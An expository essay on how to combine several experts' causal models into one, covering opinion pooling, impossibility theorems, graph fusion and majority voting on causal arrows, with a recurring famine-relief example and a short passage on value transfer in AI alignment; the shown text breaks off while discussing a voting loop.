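# Aggregating several people's causal models into one shared model

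## Causal models and what it means to combine them

A causal model is a formal description of how some things depend on others. It has a set of variables and, for each variable with causes inside the set, an equation that gives its value from the values of those causes. A person can use the model to predict the effects of an action, which correlations alone do not allow. Aggregating causal models means taking several people's models and producing one for the group, and an aggregation rule is a fixed procedure for doing this. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, describe a decision-maker on criminal justice who consults specialists in criminology, psychology, sociology and economics, each of whom may have a different account of what causes crime.

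Statisticians have long studied how to merge experts' probabilities. Causal modelling has a separate history, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Work on merging experts' causal judgments began much later. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) remarked in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* that the problem had received little attention, and Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, knew of no earlier work than that 2014 paper. Much of what Bradley and colleagues found was discouraging. In particular, they proved that no aggregation rule meets a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

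### The parts of a causal model

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as the rainfall in a season or the setting of a knob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the rest of the apparatus with a gas grill, which needs three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1. Each line is a structural equation, with an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. Unlike an algebraic equation, it can't be reversed, since the flame depends on the igniter but not vice versa. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and meat is present, the equations give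 a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

The equations become a causal graph when we draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. This is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, meaning that its edges are arrows and that following them never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow directly into it, so the parents of Flame are Gas level and Igniter. The graph contains less information than the equations, since it would look the same if Flame were the sum of Gas level and Igniter instead of their product.

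An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(Flame = 1). To work out the result, one replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. Someone who merely sees a low flame on a working grill can infer that the knob is at low, but the person who lit the kerosene learns nothing about the knob from the flame.

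Few experts on famine or crime could write equations as exact as these. A looser kind of model uses probabilities instead and relies on conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are independent given a third, Z, if learning Y does not change the probability of X once Z is known: Pr(X | Y, Z) = Pr(X | Z). For example, the harvests of two neighbouring farms rise and fall together because the same rain falls on both. If rain is all that links them, one farm's harvest does not help predict the other's once the rainfall is known.

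The causal Markov condition links such independencies to the arrows. Given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that is not downstream of it. In the chain rainfall → crop yield → famine, a person who knows the yield cannot predict famine any better by also learning the rainfall. The condition holds when the outside influences on different variables are independent. It can fail if the modeller left out a shared cause of two variables or if the variables are too coarse. For example, if rainfall is recorded only as "wet" or "dry", the two farms' harvests may still be correlated within each category.

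A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a table for each variable, listing its probabilities given its parents. The rainfall chain needs a table for rainfall, one for yield at each level of rainfall, and one for famine at each level of yield. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete course of events:

Pr(R, Y, F) = Pr(R) × Pr(Y | R) × Pr(F | Y)

An intervention on yield deletes the middle factor, because rain no longer has any say in the harvest.

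*Causal Inference* (2025) compares three main frameworks: structural equations, DAGs and potential outcomes. Potential outcomes describe what would happen to the same person or place with and without some treatment. Work on combining people's models mostly uses graphs and equations. Bradley and colleagues represent each person's opinion as a Bayesian network. Alrajeh and colleagues use a full set of structural equations, which is harder to merge because there is more to agree on.

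### Three experts on famine

The standard example in this literature comes from Bradley and colleagues. An aid agency wants to plan its famine relief in advance and asks three experts about the risk in one region. They agree on the relevant variables: rainfall (R), crop yield (Y), political conflict (P) and famine (F). They also agree that crop yield depends mainly on rainfall, and that poor yields cause famine. They disagree about how conflict causes famine. Expert 1 thinks it does so directly. Expert 2 thinks it does so only by disrupting agriculture, which lowers crop yields. Expert 3 thinks it does so in both ways, by damaging the harvest and by disrupting the distribution of food.

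| | Arrows | Parents of crop yield | Parents of famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | R → Y, Y → F, P → F | Rainfall | Crop yield, conflict |
| Expert 2 | R → Y, P → Y, Y → F | Rainfall, conflict | Crop yield |
| Expert 3 | R → Y, P → Y, Y → F, P → F | Rainfall, conflict | Crop yield, conflict |

Alrajeh and colleagues reuse the example with the first two experts exchanged, so that their Expert 1 is Expert 2 in the table.

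The difference affects what the agency should pay for. Suppose it could guarantee good harvests through irrigation and guards on the fields, which would be an intervention on Y. If Expert 2 is right, this removes the only path from conflict to famine, so the war would no longer affect the risk of famine. If Expert 1 or Expert 3 is right, people may still starve because of the fighting. A truce would reduce the risk of famine in all three models, so an agency deciding only whether to support a truce would not need to resolve the dispute.

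The experts' graphs also imply different independencies. In Expert 1's graph, conflict and crop yield are independent. In Expert 2's they are not, but conflict and famine are independent given the yield. Expert 3's graph implies neither independence. All three graphs do imply that rainfall and conflict are independent, and that rainfall adds no information about famine once the yield and the level of conflict are known. It would be odd for a pooled model to discard claims that nobody disputes, but many common ways of pooling probabilities do.

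### Four things to disagree about

The famine experts share a list of variables, but real experts may not. Alrajeh and colleagues expect experts' models to contain different variables, because experts attend to different aspects of a problem. Such models can have different arrows even when the experts agree about causes, because whether one thing causes another directly depends on what else is in the model. A fourth expert who leaves out crop yield and draws an arrow from rainfall straight to famine does not contradict the other three. Similarly, if Expert 3 added a variable for food distribution, the direct arrow from conflict to famine would disappear from that graph, even though Expert 3 had not changed their mind. Comparing two people's arrows therefore makes sense only after checking which variables each person included and whether they mean the same thing by "famine".

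People who use the same variables can still disagree about which arrows hold, as Experts 1 and 2 do. In a DAG, a missing arrow means that there is no direct influence, but a person who draws no arrow may have meant to deny the influence or may never have thought about it. In a thought experiment from *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a pulmonologist knows all about smoking and lung disease but nothing about the effects of travel, and so leaves open whether a visit to Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis. A rule that read this gap as a "no" would count the pulmonologist's ignorance as a vote against the arrow.

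Two people with identical graphs may still disagree about how strong the effects are. Suppose both accept Expert 3's arrows, but one thinks a failed harvest raises the chance of famine from 5 to 10 per cent, and the other thinks from 5 to 60 per cent. They would give very different advice. They might also disagree about how causes interact, for instance whether conflict does much harm in a year of good crops. These disagreements show up in the tables or equations, so someone who collects only graphs will miss them.

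Experts can also disagree about the root causes, the variables with no parents, which in all three famine graphs are rainfall and conflict. They may agree on the entire mechanism but differ on how likely a drought is next year. This kind of disagreement is easier to settle than a dispute over arrows, which may last many seasons, because the experts will see how much rain falls that season. But it still matters for aggregation, because averaging two experts' probabilities for drought and conflict can destroy an independence that both accept.

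A small study by Lin and colleagues provides some evidence of how far people differ. They recruited 20 participants as expert informants and gave them written descriptions of the variables in *Asia*, a benchmark network for simplified lung disease diagnosis with eight variables and eight arrows. Without seeing the true graph, the participants scored the causal relation between pairs of variables. The scores varied widely. Some people gave extreme scores nearly throughout, while others used the whole range. Participants broadly agreed on some pairs and agreed very little on others. With 20 people and one textbook network, the study is more an illustration of disagreement than a measurement of it. Lin and colleagues also plot the absolute size of the scores, which shows how firmly people asserted a link but hides cases where two people were equally sure of opposite directions.

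### Combining models without the data behind them

Causal discovery, a neighbouring field, tries to infer a causal graph from data. Friedenberg and Halpern say that if every expert had learned a model from data and could hand the data over, it would be best to learn a new model from all the data instead of combining the experts' models. They think this is usually impractical, since experts form their intuitions over years of observation, training and discussion that nobody can pass on to a decision-maker. Alrajeh and colleagues add that the original data are typically gone, leaving only what an analyst can learn by questioning the expert. Pooled data would count a famous field study once, but without the data, three experts who all learned from that study look like three independent sources.

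Data would not always settle the matter either. Suppose that three analysts share one very large data set on X, Y and Z. Every pair of variables is correlated, but X and Z are independent given Y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these probabilities cannot distinguish between three graphs without further assumptions: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z. But intervening on Y would change only Z under the first graph, only X under the second, and both under the third, so the analysts could agree on all the data and still give conflicting advice.

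The probabilities do fix a unique graph if the variables come in a known order in time, no common cause is missing, and a few technical conditions hold. Long enough records from the region could test the independencies that Experts 1 and 2 disagree about, provided that no two effects cancel exactly. Experiments would help too, but Lin and colleagues point out that they are often costly or infeasible, and that in a fast-changing setting new data may arrive too late. They recommend people's causal knowledge as a complement to data, a modest claim that seems right.

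### Why AI alignment raises the question

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, runs into the problem because people's values concern the world as they understand it. A world model is the causal model by which a person or an AI system represents how things work, and an advanced system's model will differ from a person's and be finer. Value transfer means restating values defined over the person's model in terms of the system's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) shows that the difficulty arises even for a single agent. Its example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc's tentative remedy is a map φ from states of the new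 model to probabilities over states of the old one, which lets the old utility function U score new states. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions and discovers that there are five; the map correctly sends it to the right end of the longer corridor. *The Pointers Problem* raises the same question for a human and an AI system. A person who ranks pictures of possible worlds may overlook a genocide that the pictures do not show, but would still care about it, because people also value things that they represent but never observe. Both papers start from one model. If the values of Experts 1, 2 and 3 all count, someone must either combine their models first or translate from each separately. It is also disputed whether "the human world model" refers to any one thing.

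## Pooling probabilities and losing shared independencies

The most studied way to combine experts' causal models uses only their probabilities and ignores the arrows. Each expert's Bayesian network assigns a probability to every complete course of events, and the aid agency could average those probabilities. Bradley and colleagues call this one-stage aggregation. The average might preserve the experts' causal knowledge, because causal beliefs show up in probabilities as independencies, such as the one between rainfall and conflict that all three famine experts accept. If the average makes rainfall and conflict dependent, the agency has lost a piece of that knowledge.

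### Two kinds of average

A state is one complete combination of values, such as drought, peace, a poor harvest and famine. Linear pooling gives each state ω the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities for it:

Pr(ω) = w₁ × Pr₁(ω) + … + wₙ × Prₙ(ω)

The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric mean instead. The results don't usually sum to 1, so one divides by their total, Z:

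Pr(ω) = Pr₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(ω)^wₙ / Z

Suppose one expert puts the risk of famine at 50 per cent and another at 1 per cent. With equal weights, the linear pool is 25.5 per cent and the logarithmic pool about 9 per cent. Near-certainty counts for more in a logarithmic pool, and if any expert gives a state zero probability, its pooled probability is also zero.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe the usual way to choose between such rules, which is to state the conditions a good rule should meet and see which rules meet them. One condition, event-wise independence, requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, so the group's probability of famine doesn't change when an expert revises only their probability of rainfall. Another, zero preservation, requires that an event have zero probability in the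 pool if every expert gives it zero. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that if there are at least three states, only linear pooling meets both conditions.

Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a short proof. Let X, Y and 1 − X − Y be the experts' probabilities for three states, where each letter stands for a list with one number per expert. The rule applies some function to each list, say f, g and h, and the results must sum to 1:

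f(X) + g(Y) + h(1 − X − Y) = 1

Now suppose every expert moves all the probability of the first state to the second. Zero preservation implies f(0) = 0, so g(X + Y) + h(1 − X − Y) = 1. Comparing the two equations gives g(X + Y) = f(X) + g(Y), and setting Y to zero shows that f and g are the same function. So f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y), and the only nonnegative functions with this property are weighted sums.

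Event-wise independence is much more restrictive than it looks. The proof shows that each expert's weight must be the same for every event, even if one would like to give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict. Otherwise the pooled probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose one expert gives drought, normal rain and flood probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An agency that trusted the first on drought and the second on everything else would get probabilities that sum to 1.3. Wagner also reports a result he proved with Mark Shattuck. If the experts and the pool may use only a finite set of values, such as whole percentages, the only rules that meet both conditions copy a single expert.

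Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for event-wise independence. It lets a committee work through events one at a time, and it stops a chairman from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. They also doubt that it makes sense for artificial events such as "snow or wind", because the group's probability of that event should draw on what people think about snow and about wind.

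The case for logarithmic pooling is that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that if the experts agree on how likely new evidence would be in each state, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose that the agency pools its experts' opinions in January, and that a soil survey arrives in March. The agency could update the pooled opinion, or it could ask each expert to update and then pool again. Both methods give the same result because updating multiplies every expert's probability for a state by the same factor, so the geometric mean of those probabilities is multiplied by that factor too. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other formula is externally Bayesian.

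Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators in Chain Graphs*, explain the conditions as requiring that the possibilities form a continuum and that the pooled density at any point depend, apart from rescaling, only on the experts' densities at that point, through the same formula everywhere. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, found the wider class of formulas allowed when these conditions are relaxed. It includes geometric means multiplied by a factor that is fixed for each state and does not come from any expert. Faria and Smith also cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's point that when a group's result depends on whether it pools before or after the evidence comes in, its members have a reason to fight over timing, since an expert may gain influence by insisting that the group pool first.

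A pooling rule with this property can change a probability on which everyone agrees, as an example from Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak's *Groupthink* (2014) shows. One person gives three states probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The three geometric means are all 2/7, so after rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives each state 1/3, even though both people gave the third state 2/7. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule for pooling two people's probabilities can treat both people alike, give the same result whether they update before or after pooling, and keep every probability on which they agree.

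### How averaging creates a correlation

Pennock and Wellman (1999) test both rules on a small numerical example in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*. Applied to the famine case, Expert A gives drought and conflict a probability of 0.5 each, while Expert B gives drought 0.8 and conflict 0.6. Both experts regard drought and conflict as independent, so each multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability that both occur. The pools below use equal weights.

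| State | Expert A | Expert B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and conflict | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.3670 |
| Drought only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.2997 |
| Conflict only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.1835 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.1498 |

(Pennock and Wellman print 0.41 in place of 0.285, a slip that would make the column sum to more than 1.)

The linear pool gives drought a probability of 0.65 and conflict 0.55. If they were still independent, the probability of both would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, but the pool gives 0.365. The logarithmic pool gives drought 0.667 and conflict 0.551, and the probability of both equals their product, 0.367, so drought and conflict remain independent.

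The gap in the linear pool is no accident of these numbers. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two experts' probabilities for drought, and c₁ and c₂ their probabilities for conflict. Under equal averaging, the pooled probability of both is (d₁c₁ + d₂c₂)/2, and the product of the pooled probabilities is (d₁ + d₂)(c₁ + c₂)/4. Subtracting the product from the pooled probability leaves:

(d₁c₁ + d₂c₂ − d₁c₂ − d₂c₁)/4 = (d₁ − d₂)(c₁ − c₂)/4

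This is zero only if the experts agree about drought or agree about conflict. In the example it is (−0.3)(−0.1)/4 = 0.0075, the gap between 0.365 and 0.3575. Bradley and colleagues derive the same condition for their aid agency. With unequal weights w and 1 − w, the 1/4 becomes w(1 − w), so the only way to remove the gap in every case is to give one expert all the weight. The statistician Udny Yule had noticed the effect by 1903.

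The new correlation arises because a linear pool matches the beliefs of someone who thinks that one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. Expert B thinks both drought and conflict are more likely than Expert A does. A drought is therefore evidence that B is right, which raises the chance of conflict from 55 to about 56 per cent. This is quite defensible as a forecast. But the correlation comes from the agency's uncertainty about its advisers, not from any connection between drought and conflict in the region. An agency that took it for a causal link would expect drought prevention to make conflict less likely, which neither expert believes.

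Russell and colleagues show how a group that averages its members' probabilities can also lose money. The board of an imaginary company is split into two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other bloc has the numbers reversed. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of that at 5/9, so the board accepts, with an expected profit of about $560. The anvil factory then fails, and the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The blocs still put the chance of that at 2/3 and 1/3, which average to 1/2, so the board expects to gain $500 and accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 for two bets that will return $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory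 succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered the second bet on the balloon factory succeeding instead, and the board would have lost the same amount.

The board's mistake was to average its members' probabilities again after the anvils failed, instead of updating its original average. That average contained a correlation between anvils and balloons, so updating it on the failure would have raised the balloons' chance of success to 5/9, making the second bet a bad one. A board that averages can avoid the trap only by keeping a correlation that every member rejects.

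Linear pooling also creates a practical problem for large models. Pennock and Wellman note that a Bayesian network for a linear pool would in general need an arrow between every pair of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that means more than a million numbers, however sparse the experts' own networks were. The pooled network doesn't have to be built, because the pooled probability of any event is the average of the experts' probabilities for it. Pennock and Wellman describe a system by Ng and Abramson that works roughly this way, with varying weights. It keeps each expert's network separate and combines their outputs at run time, and a prototype diagnosed diseases of the lymph system. This gives the agency usable forecasts but no shared model.

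### The impossibility theorems

Linear pooling is only one rule, and another might keep what it loses. In 1987 Christian Genest and Carl Wagner ruled out a very large class of alternatives. As Pennock and Wellman present it, their theorem has four premises:

- There are at least five possible states.
- *Proportional dependence on states.* Apart from rescaling, the pooled probability of a state depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state: Pr(ω) ∝ f(Pr₁(ω), …, Prₙ(ω)).
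- *Independence preservation.* For any two events E and F, if every expert has Pr(E | F) = Pr(E), then so does the pool.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no expert whose probabilities always become the group's.

No rule meets all of the last three conditions when the first holds. Linear and logarithmic pooling both satisfy proportional dependence on states, so neither preserves every shared independence.

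Logarithmic pooling preserved independence in the table because the table has only four states, and the minimum for a failure is five. Two yes-or-no variables are independent exactly when Pr(both) × Pr(neither) = Pr(first only) × Pr(second only). Logarithmic pooling raises each expert's probabilities to a power, multiplies them across experts and rescales, and this equation still holds after those steps. With a third variable, each of the four probabilities becomes a sum, and the geometric mean of sums generally differs from the sum of geometric means, so pooling can break the equation.

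Independence preservation is arguably too strong, because it covers every pair of events that anyone could construct. One example from Pennock and Wellman pairs "A₃ and not A₇" with "either A₇, or A₄ without A₂". People don't build causal models to track such pairs. Pennock and Wellman therefore weaken the condition to event independence preservation, which covers only pairs of the model's own variables, such as drought and conflict. The weaker condition allows one new rule, which ignores the experts and gives all states the same probability. To exclude such rules, they add unanimity, the requirement that the pool match the experts when they agree on every probability. Their Proposition 1 is that no rule satisfies event independence preservation, proportional dependence on states, unanimity and non-dictatorship together.

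The proof adapts Genest and Wagner's and needs three variables, say drought, conflict and famine. Suppose every expert regards drought and conflict as independent. Expert i also gives some probability to neither occurring, which splits into a part with famine, xᵢ, and a part without, yᵢ. Moving probability between xᵢ and yᵢ doesn't change the joint probabilities of drought and conflict. The two therefore stay independent for every expert, and so must be independent in the pool.

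By proportional dependence, each state has a pooled weight g that depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state. The move leaves the weights of all the other states alone. Independence in the pool requires

weight(both) × weight(neither) = weight(drought only) × weight(conflict only)

and three of these four quantities have not changed. So the weight of "neither", which is g(x) + g(y), can't have changed either. It depends only on the totals xᵢ + yᵢ, and much as in Wagner's proof, this forces g to be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities plus a constant. Unanimity makes the constant zero. That leaves linear pooling, which the 0.365 example rules out unless one expert has all the weight.

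Pennock and Wellman's impossibility proof needs a pair of variables that are independent on their own but become dependent, for at least one expert, once something else is known. Two causes of a common effect are an example. Rainfall and conflict may be unrelated in general, but someone who hears of a famine and then learns that the rains were good will suspect a war. Requiring a rule to keep shared independencies of this kind is enough to produce the impossibility, but a rule can keep other shared independencies.

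### What logarithmic pooling keeps and what it breaks

Logarithmic pooling keeps the independencies represented by a Markov network, a graph with plain lines instead of arrows in which each variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours. If every expert accepts the same Markov network, the logarithmic pool fits that network too (Pennock and Wellman, Proposition 3).

In the chain rainfall – crop yield – famine, no line joins rainfall and famine, so each expert's probabilities take the form a(R, Y) × b(Y, F), with no factor that contains both rainfall and famine. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of these products, which equals the product of the averaged a's and the averaged b's and so has the same form. Linear pooling takes an arithmetic mean, which generally can't be rewritten as a single product of this form, so it would link rainfall to famine directly.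 Logarithmic pooling also keeps the structure of one cause with two effects, such as rain that waters two farms.

It fails for two independent causes of one effect. Suppose Experts A and B now agree that drought and conflict are independent and have a probability of 0.5 each. They also agree that famine has a probability of 0.5 unless drought and conflict strike together. If both strike, A puts famine at 0.9 and B at 0.1. There are eight states. In the two that contain both drought and conflict, one expert has 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the other has 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the geometric mean is √(0.225 × 0.025) = 0.075. In the other six states both experts have 0.125, and so does the mean. The eight means sum to 0.9. After rescaling:

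- Pr(drought and conflict) = 0.15/0.9 = 0.167
- Pr(drought) = Pr(conflict) = 0.4/0.9 = 0.444
- Pr(drought) × Pr(conflict) = 0.198

Logarithmic pooling has changed everything the experts agreed on about the two causes, including the 25 per cent chance that they coincide. In the pooled model the chance of conflict is 0.5 in a year without drought and 0.375 in a year with one, so drought appears to make conflict less likely. This happens because the geometric mean of two different numbers is always below their arithmetic mean, so logarithmic pooling takes probability away from the states on which the experts disagree. Here they disagree only about what happens when drought and conflict coincide. Linear pooling would have kept the two causes independent in this case, because the experts agree on how likely each one is.

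Logarithmic pooling keeps the famine experts' shared independence between rainfall and famine given yield and conflict, because it is conditional on all the other variables. Pooling may lose their other shared independence, the unconditional one between rainfall and conflict, because both lead to famine in every expert's graph.

Pennock and Wellman give a procedure for building a consensus network that can hold the logarithmic pool:

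1. *Moralise.* In each expert's graph, draw a line between any two variables that share a child, then turn all the arrows into plain lines.
2. *Take the union.* Keep every line that appears in at least one expert's graph.
3. *Triangulate.* Add lines until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it, then put arrows back in a consistent order.

For the famine experts, moralising links yield and conflict in Expert 1's graph, because both cause famine there. It links rainfall and conflict in the graphs of Experts 2 and 3, where both affect yield. The union then has a line between every pair of variables except rainfall and famine, and triangulation adds no lines. The result is Expert 3's graph with an extra arrow between rainfall and conflict. If each variable has two values, this network needs 11 numbers, compared with 10 for Expert 3's graph and 15 for a table with no structure.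 The extra arrow represents only the correlation that pooling creates, not a causal effect.

Filling in the tables is quick for four variables but can be very slow for forty. The time grows in proportion to n × m² × 2^q for n experts, m variables and at most q parents per variable in the consensus network. Triangulation can add many parents even when the experts all start from the same graph, and disagreement adds more. In a later paper, *Graphical Models for Groups*, Pennock and Wellman show that computing probabilities from either kind of pool is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. They claim only that the consensus structure can represent what logarithmic pooling produces, not that the structure is correct or minimal, or that logarithmic pooling is the best rule.

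### Fusing the graphs

Other researchers began with the graphs and left the probabilities for later. Pennock and Wellman describe an algorithm that Matzkevich and Abramson published in 1992 to fuse two experts' DAGs into one. It moves arrows one at a time from the second graph into the first. If all the experts' arrows fit a single ordering of the variables, and the fused graph is to keep only independencies that everyone accepts, the result should contain every arrow that any expert drew. The famine experts' arrows all fit the order rainfall, conflict, yield, famine, so fusing their graphs gives Expert 3's graph, which keeps both shared independencies.

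Conflicting orders cause more trouble. A colleague of Expert 2 might think that poor harvests cause conflict, and not the other way round. To fit the colleague's order, the algorithm has to reverse Expert 2's arrow from conflict to yield. But Expert 2 believes that a bad harvest in a wet year suggests fighting, so in Expert 2's model rainfall is relevant to conflict once the yield is known. The reversed graph can represent this only with a new arrow from rainfall to conflict. That arrow hides the independence of rainfall and conflict, which Expert 2 believed in and the colleague may have believed in too.

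Reversing an arrow is legitimate if the arrows are just a compact way to record dependence, since the new graph can represent the same probabilities as the old one. But if the arrows are read causally, the reversed graph implies that a truce would have no effect on the harvest, while Expert 2 holds that it would improve it. This kind of fusion merges independence structures, so someone who wants a shared causal model needs a way to choose between the arrows, such as a vote.

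Fusing graphs is hard even when the goal is only to merge their independence structures. Matzkevich and Abramson proved that finding the fused graph with the fewest arrows is NP-hard. In *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, Peña (2011) looks instead for a graph that represents only independencies shared by all the given graphs and needs as few numbers as possible. He proves that there can be several non-equivalent graphs of this kind, and that finding even one is NP-hard. Two analysts could therefore apply this definition correctly and give the agency different consensus graphs. Because the problem is NP-hard, Peña resorts to Matzkevich and Abramson's heuristic, which relies on two procedures called Methods A and B. Matzkevich and Abramson had only sketched a proof that these methods work, and Peña shows that both are incorrect and corrects them.

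### Which independencies deserve protection

Genest and Wagner concluded from their theorem that independence preservation is an unreasonable demand. Russell and colleagues repeat an example of Wagner's that supports this conclusion. If a six-sided die is fair, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three, since their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3 and the probability of a six, the only number that is both, is 1/6. Suppose someone else thinks the die is loaded, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.3 for the numbers one to six. An even number then has probability 0.6, a multiple of three 0.5, and a six 0.3, so the two events are again independent. Averaging the two opinions destroys this independence, but the loss seems harmless, because both events depend on the same throw of the same die and the second person's 0.6 × 0.5 just happens to equal 0.3.

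Bradley and colleagues accept that some shared independencies are of this kind. They add that experts can agree on an independence for incompatible reasons, since graphs with opposite arrows can imply the same independence, and one cannot tell from the probabilities which reason each expert has. But they hold that a group should not overrule an independence that rests on a causal judgment everyone shares. The independence of rainfall and conflict rests on such a judgment, unlike that of the two events on the die. Dietrich and List agree, and would preserve only independencies that come from the structure of causal connections.

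This seems the better view for anyone who wants a causal model, but the theorem still applies to the narrower demand. Pennock and Wellman's proof needs only drought, conflict and a common effect, and it holds even if every expert draws the same graph for the same reasons. To preserve the agreed independencies without accepting a dictator or a rule that ignores unanimous experts, the group must give up proportional dependence on states.

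That premise is also the easiest to doubt. It makes the rule treat "drought, conflict and famine" as a label with numbers attached, and ignore that the state is made up of three variables with known relations. Faria and Smith call the condition "strong and rather arbitrary", particularly when there are several variables. In their approach, the group first agrees on a graph, and the condition applies only within each part of it, which avoids Genest and Wagner's result.

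Wagner's later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (2009), confirms that if experts of equal standing get equal weight, preserving every shared independence is impossible, with a few exceptions. But the version published in 2011 adds that a group can preserve the independence of any fixed, finite list of variables if it places more reasonable restrictions on pooling. For drought and conflict, the group might average the experts' probabilities for each and multiply the two averages. In the example with Experts A and B, this gives a probability of 0.3575 for both together, with no correlation between them.

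Even this can produce a probability that every expert rejects. Suppose one expert gives drought 0.8 and conflict 0.3, and another gives drought 0.3 and conflict 0.8. Both treat the two as independent, so both give a probability of 0.24 that they coincide. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. Linear pooling would keep the 0.24 but lose the independence. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. An insurer whose policy pays out only when drought and conflict coincide has good reason to use the 0.24 that both experts gave. An agency that wants to know whether preventing drought would also prevent conflict needs the independence, which represents the experts' shared answer to that question. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) similarly concludes in its survey of the field that no single strategy works for every occasion.

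Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss rules that return a set of probabilities instead of a single number, so that opinions of 20 and 40 per cent might pool to the whole range from 20 to 40. A set that contains only the experts' own probability functions would keep every independence they share, since each member has it, but a list of the experts' opinions is hardly a shared model. Filling in the range between them can lose shared independencies again, because the functions in between are linear pools.

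Because of the impossibility results, Bradley and colleagues propose that the group first use the experts' explicit causal judgments to settle which variables cause which, and only then choose probabilities that fit the agreed graph. Any independence that follows from the agreed arrows is built into the model from the start. The experts still need a way to arrive at one set of arrows when they have drawn different ones.

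## Voting on causal arrows

Choosing the arrows first, as Bradley and colleagues propose, turns the problem into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether rainfall directly affects crop yield or whether conflict directly affects famine. Four variables give twelve such questions, one for each ordered pair, and the obvious procedure is to vote on each. Judgment aggregation is the theory of how groups can combine yes-or-no judgments on questions that bear on one another. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gave the theory its first formal model. One of the paper's examples is a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

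| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote they find that there was a valid contract and a breach, but no liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question risks contradicting itself, so to guarantee consistency it must sometimes overrule a majority.

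List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, states that majority voting is at risk of inconsistency only when some set of three or more propositions cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from the set can. With three or more variables, the ban on loops creates such sets, because V → W, W → U and U → V cannot all be true, but any two of them can. With only two variables there is no risk, because a majority for V → W and a majority for W → V would share at least one member, who would have drawn a loop.

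### A loop that nobody drew

Bradley and colleagues give an example with a second panel of famine experts, here called J, K and L. All three agree that rainfall affects crop yields. J thinks that poor yields cause famine, which causes conflict. K thinks that famine causes conflict, which lowers yields. L thinks that conflict lowers yields, which causes famine.

| Arrow | J | K | L | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
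| Yield → famine | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Famine → conflict | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Conflict → yield | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

All three arrows pass and form a loop from yield to famine to conflict and back to yield. No expert believes in this loop, and the aid agency can't use it as a Bayesian network, because the product of the tables may give probabilities that don't sum to 1. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, where one majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x.

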